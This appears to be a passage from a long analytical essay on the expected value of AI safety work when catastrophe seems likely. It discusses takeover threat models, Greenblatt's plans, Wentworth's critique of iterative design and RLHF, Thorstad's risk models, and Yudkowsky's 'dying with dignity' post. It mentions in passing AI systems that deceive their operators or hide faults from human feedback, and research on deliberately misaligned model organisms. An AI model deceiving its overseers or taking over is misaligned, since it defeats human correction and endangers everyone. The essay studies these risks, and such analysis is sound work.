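Many researchers think the real world is somewhere in between. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI takeover through luck and imperfect effort, says events could go many different ways and that "marginal effort is most valuable" in such a situation. In another discussion, one participant guessed that huge amounts of ordinary machine learning research, done very well and at the right time, could cut the risk of takeover from 50% to 5%, a gain of more than four bits. Another participant replied that anyone who knew of such a route should write it out.

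The strength of the case depends heavily on the chance of survival in the hopeless worlds. A bit adds 167 times as many percentage points at a 50% chance of survival as at 0.1%, so medium-risk worlds can be 167 times less likely and still contribute as much to the total. If the chance in the hopeless worlds is 5% instead of 0.1%, the ratio is only 3.7. In the original example, with credences of 90% and 10%, the hopeless worlds contribute more once their chance of survival exceeds about 1.9%. Few people could say with any confidence whether the chance in their worst worlds is above or below that figure, and people would usually call both 0.1% and 5% near-certain doom.

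### Work that helps in one world and harms in another

The gains considered so far have all been positive or zero, but critics of Anthropic's approach pointed out that they can be negative. If alignment is easy, training ever larger models is fairly safe and gives researchers better systems to study. If alignment is nearly impossible, or if models begin to deceive people without warning, the same training brings catastrophe closer. Anthropic accepted this risk because some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and evidence from such models might be needed to convince the world that they are dangerous.

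One critic replied that a company that expects larger models to surprise it should slow down. A slight increase in size had raised models' accuracy at adding three-digit numbers from almost zero to 80%, and nobody could explain the jump. The critic wanted researchers to work out exactly what had changed between GPT-3 and GPT-4 before training anything bigger. The critic also suspected that a company could justify almost anything by spreading its belief evenly over all scenarios, since it could answer any objection by appealing to a different scenario.

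Summing over worlds properly rules out that move, because people have to estimate a single action's effect in every world, including those where it does harm. Suppose the optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic scenarios each get a third of the credence, and a company adds ten points to the chance of survival in the intermediate one by training larger models. If the same training takes away ten points in the pessimistic scenario and changes nothing in the optimistic one, the net effect is zero.

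Whether it could do that much damage depends on why the pessimistic worlds are so bad. If the chance of survival is only 0.1%, it can't fall by ten percentage points. But humanity may still be able to survive in a world where alignment is impossible, because it could decide not to build the systems. If there is a 15% chance of such a decision and a faster race cuts it to 5%, the harm cancels the whole benefit. The critic's objection is therefore stronger against somebody who thinks a halt could save those worlds than against somebody who thinks they are lost anyway.

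Another critic worried that the companies most willing to speed up AI in exchange for safety gains in medium-risk worlds would be those that are too optimistic about the difficulty. Every company's estimate of the difficulty contains some error, so even if the industry's estimates are right on average, the company that acts has probably overestimated the benefit. Its advances will also leak to its rivals.

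Preparing for the worst can also do harm in better worlds. The same writer who recommends attention to tractable worlds worries that policies designed for an intractable one would backfire if alignment turns out to be tractable. A person who favours a drastic policy because she expects doom should therefore weigh the harm it would do if she is wrong, just as Anthropic should weigh the harm its models would do if alignment fails.

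### Worlds where trial and error fails

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Olah's. Engineers usually build something, see what goes wrong and fix it. If this works for AI, he argues, humanity probably survives. Most worlds where AI kills everyone must then be ones where trial and error fails, so people who want to reduce the risk should concentrate on those.

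Sudden jumps in AI's power and deceptive systems could defeat trial and error, but Wentworth thinks duller failures are a more robust threat to it. For example, a software executive who pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on his dashboard will soon have software that fails silently. Wentworth sees the same fault in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge a model's behaviour and training pushes it towards whatever they approve of. This fixes some problems but leaves the ones people can't see.

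People may also fail to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines an AI system that designs a cheap fusion generator anyone can build in a garage. The generator works perfectly, and the plans spread around the world before anyone notices that it is easy to turn into a bomb. No amount of testing whether it produces electricity would have shown this.

Wentworth's argument is about where the danger is, but more work may reduce the danger most elsewhere. In the example with credences of 90% and 10%, the hopeless worlds contain about 95% of the total probability of doom, but about 95% of the gain from one bit comes from the medium-risk worlds. His conclusion follows only if the work also achieves enough in the worlds where trial and error fails. A reader raised the related objection that people should expect to be worse at solving problems without trial and error, since most technical progress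 comes from it.

Another critic thought Wentworth had ignored the intermediate cases. Trial and error can work more or less well, and humanity survives if it works well enough. RLHF might improve it enough for survival, or might be too weak. Wentworth answered that these cases were too improbable to matter. Companies already fix the faults their customers notice, so he thought it would take a strange coincidence for that effort to fall short and for a little extra research on RLHF to make up the difference.

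The critic replied that if failure is nearly certain, the best plan is probably to aim at the worlds where humanity narrowly succeeds or narrowly fails, even if these are only 5% of the total. The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose these near misses have 5% of the credence and a 50% chance of survival, while the other worlds have a 1% chance. One bit then adds 0.83 percentage points to the overall chance of survival through the near misses and 0.93 through the other worlds, so the two groups are about equally important. If the other worlds have only a 0.1% chance, they contribute 0.09 points and the critic is clearly right.

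Wentworth makes a stronger point when he says that an extra person rarely does the most good by adding to what everyone already does. But there is evidence against his assumption that companies will fix visible problems by themselves. *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, a July 2026 essay by the head of a think tank that campaigns on AI risk, quotes Buck Shlegeris of the safety group Redwood Research. Shlegeris now thinks that a list of about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the misalignment problem, but he has become far more pessimistic about how many of them companies have the time or willingness to carry out.

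The same essay cites ratings of AI companies' risk management by the organisation SaferAI. The best company scores 35%, while a company that adopted every good practice used anywhere in the industry would score 59%. This suggests that known improvements can go unused for a long time, although the scores don't measure how well models are aligned, and the essay's author has an interest in showing that companies need outside pressure. If known improvements do go unused, humanity could die in a world where the technical problem was easy, and people who get companies to apply existing methods could make a real difference there.

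Researchers can also try to make trial and error work where it currently doesn't. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so they know what a successful test should find. They can practise on these before they face a system that hides its goals. This work addresses the failures that concern Wentworth, and if the artificial cases are enough like the real ones, it would give ordinary engineering a chance in some of his hopeless worlds.

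### How many people are already there

The calculations so far compare equal numbers of bits, but comparing equal numbers of people can give a different result. In the example with credences of 90% and 10%, suppose that 1,000 people work on problems that matter in the medium-risk worlds, 20 work on problems that matter in the hopeless ones, and doubling either group adds one bit in the worlds where its work matters. Doubling the larger group takes 1,000 recruits and adds 1.67 points, while doubling the smaller one takes 20 recruits and adds 0.09. On average, each recruit to the smaller group adds about 2.7 times as much as each recruit to the larger one.

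The small group's advantage is smaller when only one person joins. She would add about 0.0045 points in the small group and 0.0025 in the large one, a ratio of 1.8. This ratio is lower than the one for a doubling because, at even odds, the first recruits add more than later ones, so the average over a doubling understates what the next person would add in the large group.

This result is easy to reverse. If her credence in the hopeless worlds is below about 83%, with the rest on the medium-risk ones, she does more good in the large group. She also does more good there if doubling the effort gains only half a bit in the hopeless worlds. That is quite possible, since a world may be hopeless because research there keeps running into dead ends.

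The assumption about doublings also implies that about 20,000 people would have an even chance of success in a hopeless world, if 20 people have a 0.1% chance and the odds grow in proportion to the number of people. A field that size is large but possible, and most people who call a world hopeless would deny that it could be saved so easily. If an even chance would take more than about 36,000 people, the extra person should join the medium-risk group.

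*Saturating the difficulty levels of alignment* suggests a simpler rule: spread people over the levels of difficulty in proportion to how likely each level is. This is exactly right if every doubling of effort adds the same number of percentage points to the chance of success in every world. An extra person's contribution is then proportional to c/n, where c is the credence in that world and n is the number of people already working on it. The contributions are equal when n is proportional to c. With 1,020 people and the same credences, 918 should work on the hopeless worlds.

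A doubling is unlikely to add as many points in a hopeless world as in a medium-risk one. If it adds a hundredth as many, the hopeless worlds should get about 84 people, which is far fewer than 918 but still about four times the 20 in the example. Even someone who rejects the simple rule might therefore conclude that too few people are working on the hopeless worlds.

There are no good counts of how many people work on each kind of world, partly because many projects would help in several. The available figures count people by type of work. According to *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, AI safety governance has around 500 people in about 45 non-technical organisations, and the United States has 3.6 governance researchers for every advocate. The essay favours equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher. If the hopeless worlds are those that only a political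 halt could save, the small number of advocates is some evidence that people neglect them. But there may also be few advocates because advocacy is hard to do well. The essay mentions that ten minutes of careful doorstep conversation, one of the best methods of persuasion known, moves attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations.

### Worlds that people can change

The formula treats credences as fixed. That is reasonable for the technical difficulty of alignment, since no amount of effort will make a hard problem easy if it was hard all along. It is less reasonable for political will. A campaign could change how seriously companies and governments take the danger, and so change which world people end up in. The total gain then has a second part:

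total gain = sum of (credence × change in survival chance) + sum of (change in probability × survival chance).

The first part is the gain from making a given world safer, and the second is the gain from making a safer world more likely.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, divides possible futures by political will. An AI-generated abstract of his *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) describes five plans. In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows ten years of safety work while AI develops slowly. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company gets limited computing power and little support from the company. In Plan E, almost nobody makes a dedicated effort, and the main task is to create political will.

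The abstract puts the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E, and says people should mostly try to advance Plans C and D. *The current bottleneck is political will not research* puts the risk under Plan D at about 45%. It describes Plan D as close to today's situation, with perhaps ten people at each company trying to put safety measures in place. It also reports that Greenblatt has since raised his estimate for Plan A to about 19%, in the figures for *AI 2040*, a scenario built around an agreement between the United States and China.

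By Greenblatt's numbers, even Plan E leaves a one-in-four chance of avoiding takeover, so none of these worlds is hopeless and his advice is mainly about choosing among worlds where work can help. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A adds 0.38 points to the chance of avoiding takeover with his original figures, or 0.26 with the newer figure for Plan A. Moving a point from Plan E to Plan D adds 0.30, and that may only require a company to give a few people some computing power, while Plan A requires a treaty. This is a good reason to work on the less ambitious plans. Someone who thinks Plan D is 50% likely could also match the 0.26 points by cutting the takeover risk within Plan D from 45% to about 44.5%.

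The think tank's head objects that Greenblatt's framework treats political will as a given, when people can also raise it. Raising it helps even without reaching Plan A, because each step along the scale reduces the risk. But this argument doesn't show that campaigning for Plan A does more good than helping the safety teams in Plan D. That depends on how much a year of campaigning would shift the probabilities, which nobody has measured.

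Plan C may also be less safe than its place on the scale suggests. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a rough draft of a strategy for Plan C that Greenblatt helped to write. It assumes that the leading company is responsible, has a lead of one to twelve months and is willing to make large sacrifices to slow down for several months. Even so, it says that takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome". The most likely outcome can have a probability below 50%, but the phrase is hard to reconcile with an estimate well below the 45% for Plan D.

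A person who expects doom would assign a higher risk to every plan, which can make political will more or less important. If she thinks the risk is 99% under Plan D and 90% under Plan A, moving a percentage point of probability from D to A lowers the overall risk by only 0.09 points. If she instead thinks the risk under Plan A is 50%, the same move lowers it by 0.49 points, more than on Greenblatt's own figures. So a pessimist has more reason than Greenblatt to try for Plan A if she believes ten extra years would give researchers a real chance, and less if she thinks those years would achieve little.

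## What a small gain in the chance of survival is worth

In an expected value calculation, every percentage point of survival probability is worth the same. Suppose someone draws one ball at random from a box of a hundred, where white means survival and black means doom. Replacing a black ball with a white one changes the outcome only if that ball is drawn, which has a one in a hundred chance of happening whatever colour the other balls are. Going from no white balls to one is therefore worth as much as going from fifty to fifty-one. A risk-averse person should agree, because risk aversion affects how people compare larger prizes with smaller ones, and here the only prize is survival.

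People don't choose by expected value when their own lives are at stake. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described a *certainty effect*, in which a change in probability seems to matter more if it makes something certain or impossible. *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth* (Pratt and Zeckhauser, 1996) gives an example: people value cutting a risk of death from 30% to 20% less than cutting it from 10% to zero. Kahneman and Tversky also found that people give small probabilities too much weight, which helps explain why they buy lottery tickets. These tendencies could make raising the chance of survival from zero to 1% feel much more important than raising it from 5% to 6%, though the two gains are equal in expected value.

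But the two gains are equally valuable only if survival is worth the same in both cases. Someone who expects AI to destroy humanity this century may think that, if it doesn't, something else will in the next.

### What survival buys

It seems natural that reducing a risk is worth more when the risk is high. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, argued that for risks to humanity's survival the opposite is often true. His starting point is a simple model by the philosopher Toby Ord. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also brings the same probability of extinction, r, and nothing has any value afterwards. The expected value of the future is then

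v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% per century, the future is worth only four centuries of human life. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

Now suppose somebody cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. The probability of surviving the century rises by f × r. Surviving it is worth v for the century itself plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after, which adds up to v/r. The gain is therefore f × r × v/r, which equals f × v. Because the risk cancels out, halving a risk of 20% is worth as much as halving one of 2%. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth no more than one century. An action that reduced this century's risk by a trillionth of itself would be worth a trillionth of a century, and Thorstad notes that lifting several people out of poverty may do more good.

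The result is worse for the pessimist if she measures the gain in percentage points. Adding one point to the chance of survival is worth 0.01 × v/r, which is 0.5v when the risk is 2% per century, 0.05v when it is 20%, and about 0.011v when it is 90%.

This does not refute the equal-worth claim, because the model assumes the same risk for this century and all later ones. If the two can differ, one extra percentage point is worth 0.01 × (v + the expected value of the later centuries), which doesn't depend on this century's risk.

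| Risk this century | Risk in later centuries | Value of one added point |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 0.011v |
| 90% | 20% | 0.05v |
| 90% | 90% for one more century, then 0.1% | 1.0v |
| 90% | 0.1% | 10v |
| 20% | 0.1% | 10v |

Raising the chance of surviving this century by one percentage point is worth about 900 times as much if the danger then passes as it is if the danger stays at 90% per century. If the danger does pass, the gain is worth the same whether someone puts this century's risk at 90% or 20%.

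The pessimist might try to justify a high value for safety work without assuming that the danger will pass, by arguing that later centuries will be better than this one, perhaps because more people will be alive and they will live longer. *High risk, low reward* works through several versions of this argument. In one, the value of a century grows with the square of its number, so the tenth century is worth a hundred times the first. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950v when the risk is 0.2% per century but only 4.5v when it is 20%. At 90%, the same formula gives 0.14v. Growth adds far less for the pessimist than for the optimist because she doesn't expect anyone to be there to enjoy it.

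Another option is to reduce the risk in every future century, for example by founding an institution that never fails. Permanently cutting the risk per century from 20% to 18% is worth five ninths of a century. Cutting it to 2% is worth 45 centuries, but few people would claim that anything they do now will still be protecting humanity in a million years.

That leaves the *time of perils* hypothesis, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan. On this view, risk is high now because humanity has recently acquired dangerous technology, and it will fall very low once people have learned to manage that technology. The value of reducing risk now depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. If risk is 20% per century and later falls to 0.1%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16v if the danger lasts two centuries, 2.8v if it lasts ten, and 0.1v if it lasts fifty. If risk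 is 90% per century during the dangerous period, the value drops much faster. Adding a second dangerous century divides it by about ten, and adding a third divides it by nearly ten again.

Thorstad illustrates this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a dangerous period, and a long and happy life ahead if she survives it. If the period is one weekend, she should spend heavily on staying alive. If it is a whole year, she will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she should try to enjoy the days she has. This resembles the advice that people who are sure of doom should spend their remaining years on something other than AI safety. The reasoning applies to AI only if humanity would still face many more dangers of the same size after surviving the arrival of advanced AI.

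These figures are small only compared with the enormous value that some philosophers assign to the future. If a century is worth about ten billion human lives, 0.011v is still more than a hundred million lives. Thorstad accepts that some work on these risks may be worth doing just for the sake of people alive today.

### Whether the danger would pass

*High risk, low reward* considers three reasons to expect risk to fall and finds each too weak. The first is that humanity will grow wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but these seem unlikely to have a large enough effect. Several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population, so a single world government would care about at most twenty times as many people as their governments do now. A pessimist needs risk to fall by much more than a factor of twenty.

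The second reason comes from an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is among the best arguments available, but the model treats consumption as the source of the danger, while pessimists blame new technology. It also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, which pessimists deny. The third reason is that people will settle other planets. Settlements would help against asteroids, but an AI system able to take over the Earth could probably also overpower a few colonists on Mars.

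People worried about AI would usually give a different reason for expecting risk to fall, which is that a superintelligent system with good goals could manage every later danger. Thorstad mentions a version of this idea, in which AI puts civilisation under the control of a single entity, but sets it aside in a footnote as too difficult to settle in one paper. Readers of a summary by Harris disagreed about whether Thorstad should have done so. One thought that AI was the main reason anybody believes risk will fall, so leaving it out made the argument a straw man. Another thought that one paper should deal with one thing, and that an aligned, godlike AI that fixes everything was an unproven idea popular in a few subcultures. This second reader found the paper useful for showing that the astronomical value of reducing risk depends on risk falling later, which many people hadn't noticed.

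For somebody who expects doom from AI, the value of a small gain in the chance of survival depends partly on how humanity survives. Suppose researchers solve alignment and build a superintelligent system that does what people want. Such a system might detect engineered viruses early and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival, so a 0.1% risk of catastrophe per century is at least imaginable. But several such systems might serve hostile governments, or the systems might quickly invent weapons that nobody knows how to defend against.

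If humanity survives by banning dangerous AI, the danger remains for as long as the ban could fail. Suppose a ban has a 10% chance of collapsing in any century, and a collapse has a 90% chance of leading to doom. The risk is then 9% per century, and a percentage point of survival probability is worth about 0.11v. It would be worth ninety times as much if the risk fell to 0.1% per century. A point gained through a ban would be worth as much as a point gained through alignment only if the ban lasted until somebody made AI safe, or was far more stable than in this example.

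A pessimist doesn't have to be confident that the danger will pass. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that the risk will fall from 90% to 0.1%, and a 90% chance that it will stay at 90%, the average value of a point is about 1v. Even a 1% chance of the fall gives 0.11v, ten times the figure for constant risk. Her answer comes almost entirely from a scenario she thinks is unlikely. That is also a weakness, since anyone could defend almost any project by pointing to a small chance of an enormous benefit.

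Centuries are also too long a unit for a danger that might come and go within a decade. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán extends the model to single years, lets the risk vary from year to year, and asks how long an action's effect lasts. For example, a law restricting computing power might last only five years before a new government repeals it.

Suppose the risk of doom is 20% a year for ten years and then becomes very low. The chance of surviving the ten years is 10.7%. Halving the risk for just the first year raises this to 12.1%, a gain of 1.3 points. Halving it for the first five years gains 8.6 points, and halving it for all ten gains 24. The ten-year gain is more than ten times the one-year gain because survival requires getting through every year, and the same pattern holds whenever survival needs several things to go right.

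### Money that is no use to the dead

On the analysis so far, an extra percentage point of survival probability is worth the same whether the starting chance is 5% or 50%, if the future is equally good in both cases. One argument, which Pratt and Zeckhauser call the "dead-anyway" effect, is that people should still pay more for that point when they are likely to die. Money is usually worth less to a person after her death than while she is alive, so someone who will probably die gives up little by spending it. Pratt and Zeckhauser say that a patient with a fatal disease may rationally spend nearly everything she owns on a small chance of a cure.

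The mechanism is easy to see for a small reduction in risk. The most a person should pay for each unit of risk removed is

(utility of being alive − utility of being dead) / (expected utility of one more dollar).

As the risk of death rises, the numerator stays the same but the denominator shrinks, because the person is less likely to be alive to spend the dollar.

Pratt and Zeckhauser use an example in which someone with wealth w has a utility of ln w if she dies and 10 + 5 ln w if she lives. With a wealth of 50, she would pay 2.5 to cut her risk of death from 1% to zero, 4.0 to cut it from 50% to 49%, and 9.3, almost a fifth of her wealth, to cut it from 95% to 94%.

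The certainty effect leads people to do the opposite. Kahneman and Tversky asked about Russian roulette with a six-chamber gun, and found that people would pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. A rational player should pay more to remove one of four, because she still has an even chance of dying with three bullets left, and she will have no use for the money if she dies.

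A *high-payment* effect works against this. The more somebody pays, the poorer she becomes, and the harder it is to part with each further dollar. For large reductions in risk, this can outweigh the dead-anyway effect. This is why Pratt and Zeckhauser think a town might pay a million dollars to remove a danger that kills one tenth of a person on average, while someone facing the 10% risk alone would be unlikely to pay that much.

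They also deny that governments should value a small gain in the chance of survival as highly as a dying patient does. A health service spends everyone's money, and most of those people will survive and have other uses for it. Before they knew who would fall ill, people would agree to spend the money wherever it saved the most lives, so the government should correct for the dead-anyway effect.

Extinction removes the reason for that correction, because if AI kills everybody, no healthy taxpayers are left to miss the money. A society that puts its risk of doom at 95% should therefore be willing to give up much more of its savings for one extra percentage point of survival chance than a society that puts it at 5%. Annuities, the usual way to avoid the effect, wouldn't help either. *The Dead-anyway Effect Revis(it)ed* (2002) points out that the argument assumes there are no annuities or life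 insurance. An annuity lets a person give up money she would leave behind if she died in return for more if she lives. This works because the survivors receive what the dead give up, and when everyone dies together, there are no survivors.

The argument is much weaker for money that people would spend before the danger arrives. If doom is ten years away, ten years of food, holidays and medical care are still worth having, however certain the end is. So the effect makes using up pensions and long-term investments less of a sacrifice, but not giving up a pleasant decade to work on alignment. It also doesn't make the work more effective. For example, a society may be willing to pay ten times as much for each percentage point of survival when the price has risen a hundredfold.

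A high chance of catastrophe can also reduce the value of donating to charities that compete with AI safety for money. Suppose a donation saves a young child who would normally live another 60 years. If there is a 95% chance that everyone dies in five years, the child can expect only 5 + 0.05 × 55, or about 7.8, more years, so the donation loses nearly seven eighths of its value. A donor who expects catastrophe therefore has a reason to move money from projects with distant benefits to safety work, but she has the same reason to move it to projects that relieve pain this year.

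### One person's chance of making the difference

To estimate the value of their own work, an individual has to multiply the value of survival by much less than one percentage point. Critics have therefore called AI safety a *Pascal's mugging*, after a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a wallet and promises an astronomically large reward in return. The stranger is almost certainly lying, but he can always name a reward so large that handing over the wallet has the higher expected value.

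Whether AI safety work is a Pascal's mugging depends on the chance that the work makes the difference, so people are wrong when they say it can't be one because doom is quite likely. Suppose God will toss a coin at the end of time and send everybody to heaven or hell, and a man in an alley offers to fix the toss in exchange for a wallet. There is a 50% chance of hell, but nobody should hand over a wallet, since the man almost certainly has no influence over the coin. Similarly, a p(doom) of 99% doesn't show that one more researcher would make a difference, and if it is high because the problem is nearly impossible, it suggests that she wouldn't.

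There are a few rough published estimates of one worker's effect.

| Main assumptions | Reduction in the chance of doom from one worker |
|---|---|
| 350 people work on AI safety; 100,000 would cut the risk by 20 points, with returns that grow with the logarithm of their number | 49 in a million |
| Growing from 350 people to 10,000 would cut the risk by 10 points, with each recruit adding the same amount | 10 in a million |
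| 350 people cut the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of the good | 31 in a million for the middle worker, 286 on average |
| Catastrophe has a 0.75% chance, each doubling of research removes 5% of that risk, and a new graduate works for under four years | about 0.04 in a million |

The first three estimates come from a set of models that assume a risk above 20%. The last comes from a student who was deciding on a career and chose deliberately cautious figures. He also assumed that only 30% of the graduate's contribution is work that nobody else would have done. His numbers imply the figure of 0.04 in a million, but he gave his result in money, valuing the career at $13.6 million in donations to the best global health charities. That value counts about 90 billion present and future people. Counting only the eight billion alive today reduces it to about $1.2 million, which is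 still a lot for under four years' work.

Much of the disagreement is about how much risk the field could remove. The figure is 20 percentage points in the first model and a small part of less than one point in the last. The models also go out of date quickly. There were about 1,100 people in the field by a September 2025 count, which changes the first model's result from 49 in a million to 16. The next recruit would also add less than the average of 286, because returns diminish.

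To adapt the first model to a world where catastrophe looks almost certain, suppose that 100,000 people would add only 0.2 percentage points to the chance of survival. Adding one person to a field of 1,100 then raises that chance by about 0.16 in a million, which saves 1,300 lives in expectation if eight billion are at stake. The best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, so someone who could instead give them $1 million over her career would save about 200. On these numbers, AI safety is still the better choice, even though she expects it to fail. Donating becomes the better choice if she thinks her chance of making the difference between survival and catastrophe is below about 1 in 40 million.

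Such a comparison is not very reliable. Charity evaluators have good evidence for the $5,000 figure, often from randomised trials, but nobody has measured how much any amount of safety research reduces the risk. If most projects achieve little, an estimate that one of them achieves a huge amount is more likely to be wrong than an estimate that it achieves an ordinary amount, so it makes sense to lower the large estimate.

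The estimates also leave out the harm that safety workers can do. One critic of the student's calculation thinks much past safety research made AI easier to sell, which sped up its development. Another thinks exaggerated claims of progress do damage by giving false hope, and that even useless work does harm by taking up attention. The quantity that matters is the chance of averting doom minus the chance of causing it. In one model, a small AI safety project has a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 70% chance of helping if it has one. If the good and bad effects were equally large, the possible harm would cancel three sevenths of the expected benefit. If the chance of helping were only 50%, the harm would cancel the whole benefit. People in the field disagree about which well-known projects have done harm, so a newcomer can't assume her own project has a 70% chance of helping. She needs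 to explain how earlier work went wrong and why hers is different.

### When the chance really is tiny

People routinely take precautions against risks as small as one in ten million. Pratt and Zeckhauser mention a guardrail on a dangerous stretch of road that cuts the risk of death by one in a million for each of a million passers-by. The guardrail saves one life on average, and few people would call building it a case of Pascal's mugging.

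The difficulty is greater in the worst worlds. Soares guessed that if Earth is doomed, the chance of luck saving it might be below 1 in 4 × 10²². Suppose a worker's chance of making the difference were also about that size. If only the people alive today counted, her work would be almost worthless. But by one estimate, 10³⁶ people could eventually live in the Milky Way. Counting them, her work would save 25 trillion lives in expectation, more than three thousand times the number of people now alive. If she maximized expected value, she would take this chance rather than save everyone on Earth from some other danger for certain.

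Philosophers call the willingness to accept such conclusions *fanaticism*, and Thorstad cites Monton and Smith for the worry that it gives too much weight to tiny chances of astronomical gains. But the argument for fanaticism is surprisingly strong. A 50% chance of saving a billion lives seems better than saving a million for certain, and a 25% chance of saving a trillion seems better still. If halving the chance and multiplying the number of lives by a thousand is always an improvement, then after 75 steps the best option is a chance of about 1 in 4 × 10²² of saving an astronomical number of lives. Anyone who rejects that option has to say which step made things worse, or deny that a series of improvements must end with something better than it started with.

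The main alternative is to treat probabilities below some threshold as zero. This resolves the mugger case and matches how people behave, since they ignore the risk of being hit by a meteorite when they plan their day. But it is hard to say where the threshold should be, or why a chance just above it should count in full while one just below it counts for nothing. Small risks also add up. Someone who ignores a one-in-a-million risk of death a million times has a 63% chance of dying.

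The same problem arises when many people work together. Suppose 10,000 researchers each have a one-in-a-million chance of averting doom, and these chances add up. Together they raise the chance of survival by one percentage point, which is worth 80 million lives even if nobody counts future generations. If each researcher rounds their own chance down to zero and stops working, that whole percentage point is lost. Someone who ignores chances below a certain threshold could avoid this by applying the threshold to the group's combined chance. The researchers would then carry on, because one percentage point is far above any threshold that people would normally propose. But if each researcher had only a 1 in 4 × 10²² chance, their combined chance would be about 1 in 4 × 10¹⁸, which is small enough that the person applying the threshold could still tell them to stop.

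## "Dying with dignity" as a goal for people who expect to fail

A researcher can accept that a tiny chance of averting doom is worth working for and still struggle to find the motivation. Yudkowsky wrote about this problem in a post on 1 April 2022. Because survival seemed unattainable to him, he suggested that people try to help humanity die with "slightly more dignity".

Yudkowsky thought nobody had a workable plan. MIRI had failed to solve alignment, and he expected everyone else to fail too. At best, he thought, Olah's interpretability research might let somebody at DeepMind warn that a model could be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know. They would carry on, because the warning might be mistaken and rival projects would be close behind. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic both held back, he expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy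 the world about a year later.

Yudkowsky still thought such work was worth doing. He considered it more dignified for humanity to die after someone had warned the managers, or at least looked for a way to warn them, than after nobody had tried. He also thought it more dignified that MIRI had tried and failed, because if nobody had seriously attempted alignment, people would have faced the end wondering whether one serious attempt would have been enough.

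### Counting dignity in bits

Yudkowsky defined dignity mathematically, although these examples make it sound like a matter of reputation. He measures it by humanity's log-odds of survival, so a project that doubles a very small chance of survival adds one bit of dignity. He chose this unit because percentages hide progress when survival is very unlikely, and a doubling can look like a change "from 0% to 0%". Doubling a 0.01% chance of survival adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, but it earns about as much dignity as raising the chance from 50% to about 67%.

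Each bit doubles the odds of survival, so about 13 bits would raise a 0.01% chance to roughly even, and three would raise it to only 0.08%. Yudkowsky acknowledged that enough bits would save the world but told readers not to get their hopes up. He expected only a handful of projects to contribute a few bits, while bad news made the situation look even worse.

He also said that anyone who helps humanity die with one more dignity point earns a hundred points herself. The number has no mathematical basis, but it makes a small contribution feel like a personal achievement, which she can have even if everyone dies.

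Yudkowsky also had a practical reason for the goal. If he was wrong about something fundamental and the problem turned out to be easier than he thought, people could take advantage of this only if they had prepared well. He didn't expect to be wrong in such a convenient way, because an engineer who misunderstands rocketry usually gets an earlier explosion rather than a rocket that needs half the fuel. But preparing for a lucky surprise takes much the same work as earning dignity, so someone who stops hoping for survival can keep doing what might bring it about.

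### Honesty, panic and the pace of work

Much of the post is questions and answers about how people who expect doom should behave. Neither calmly accepting death nor panicking in public earns dignity, since neither improves the odds. Yudkowsky advised anyone who needed a breakdown to have it in private or with a trusted friend, because public panic leads others to associate belief in the danger with people who can't control themselves. That association would hurt if a real opportunity came up later.

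He also rejected lying to keep people calm or to raise money, because if good people lie, nobody can learn from what they say, and they can't coordinate even with one another. For years he had tried not to alarm people, and he didn't think it had helped. He now thought that speaking plainly improved the odds slightly, even if some listeners reacted badly.

Yudkowsky argued that people who expect the end of the world should not turn to extreme and unethical schemes to prevent it. His main reason was that such schemes don't work in real life, because the people who devise them overlook the indirect harm. He added that "my ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure", meaning that a person might be tempted to break a rule if it would really save the world, but not if everyone will die anyway.

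The second argument depends on probability instead of log-odds. Suppose a lie would add one bit to the log-odds of survival. At even odds it would raise the chance of survival by 16.7 percentage points, and at 0.01% by only about 0.01 points, so the temptation is much weaker when doom is nearly certain. But somebody who cared only about dignity points would find the lie equally tempting in both cases. The first argument doesn't have this problem, since a scheme that backfires lowers the log-odds too.

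Yudkowsky's remarks about his own work also rely on probability. He seems to have used dignity to motivate himself and probability to decide how much to sacrifice. He said he had fought hardest when survival seemed to have about a 50% chance, where the curve is steep, and had partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard. This is a sensible way to spread effort over a lifetime, because the same small push adds 2,500 times as many percentage points at 50% as at 0.01%. If he had valued each bit equally, the falling odds would have given him no reason to slow down.

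### Which parts were a joke

The post appeared on April Fool's Day, which confused readers. In its last answers, Yudkowsky assured a questioner that it was all an April Fool's joke, then told him to decide which mental world to live in by working out what is true. A colleague at MIRI soon posted a clarification, which Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, explaining that only two parts were jokes: the title, which presented death with dignity as MIRI's new strategy, and the answer claiming that the post was a joke. The colleague wrote that the rest was Yudkowsky's honest view, along with a way of thinking he had found fairly motivating.

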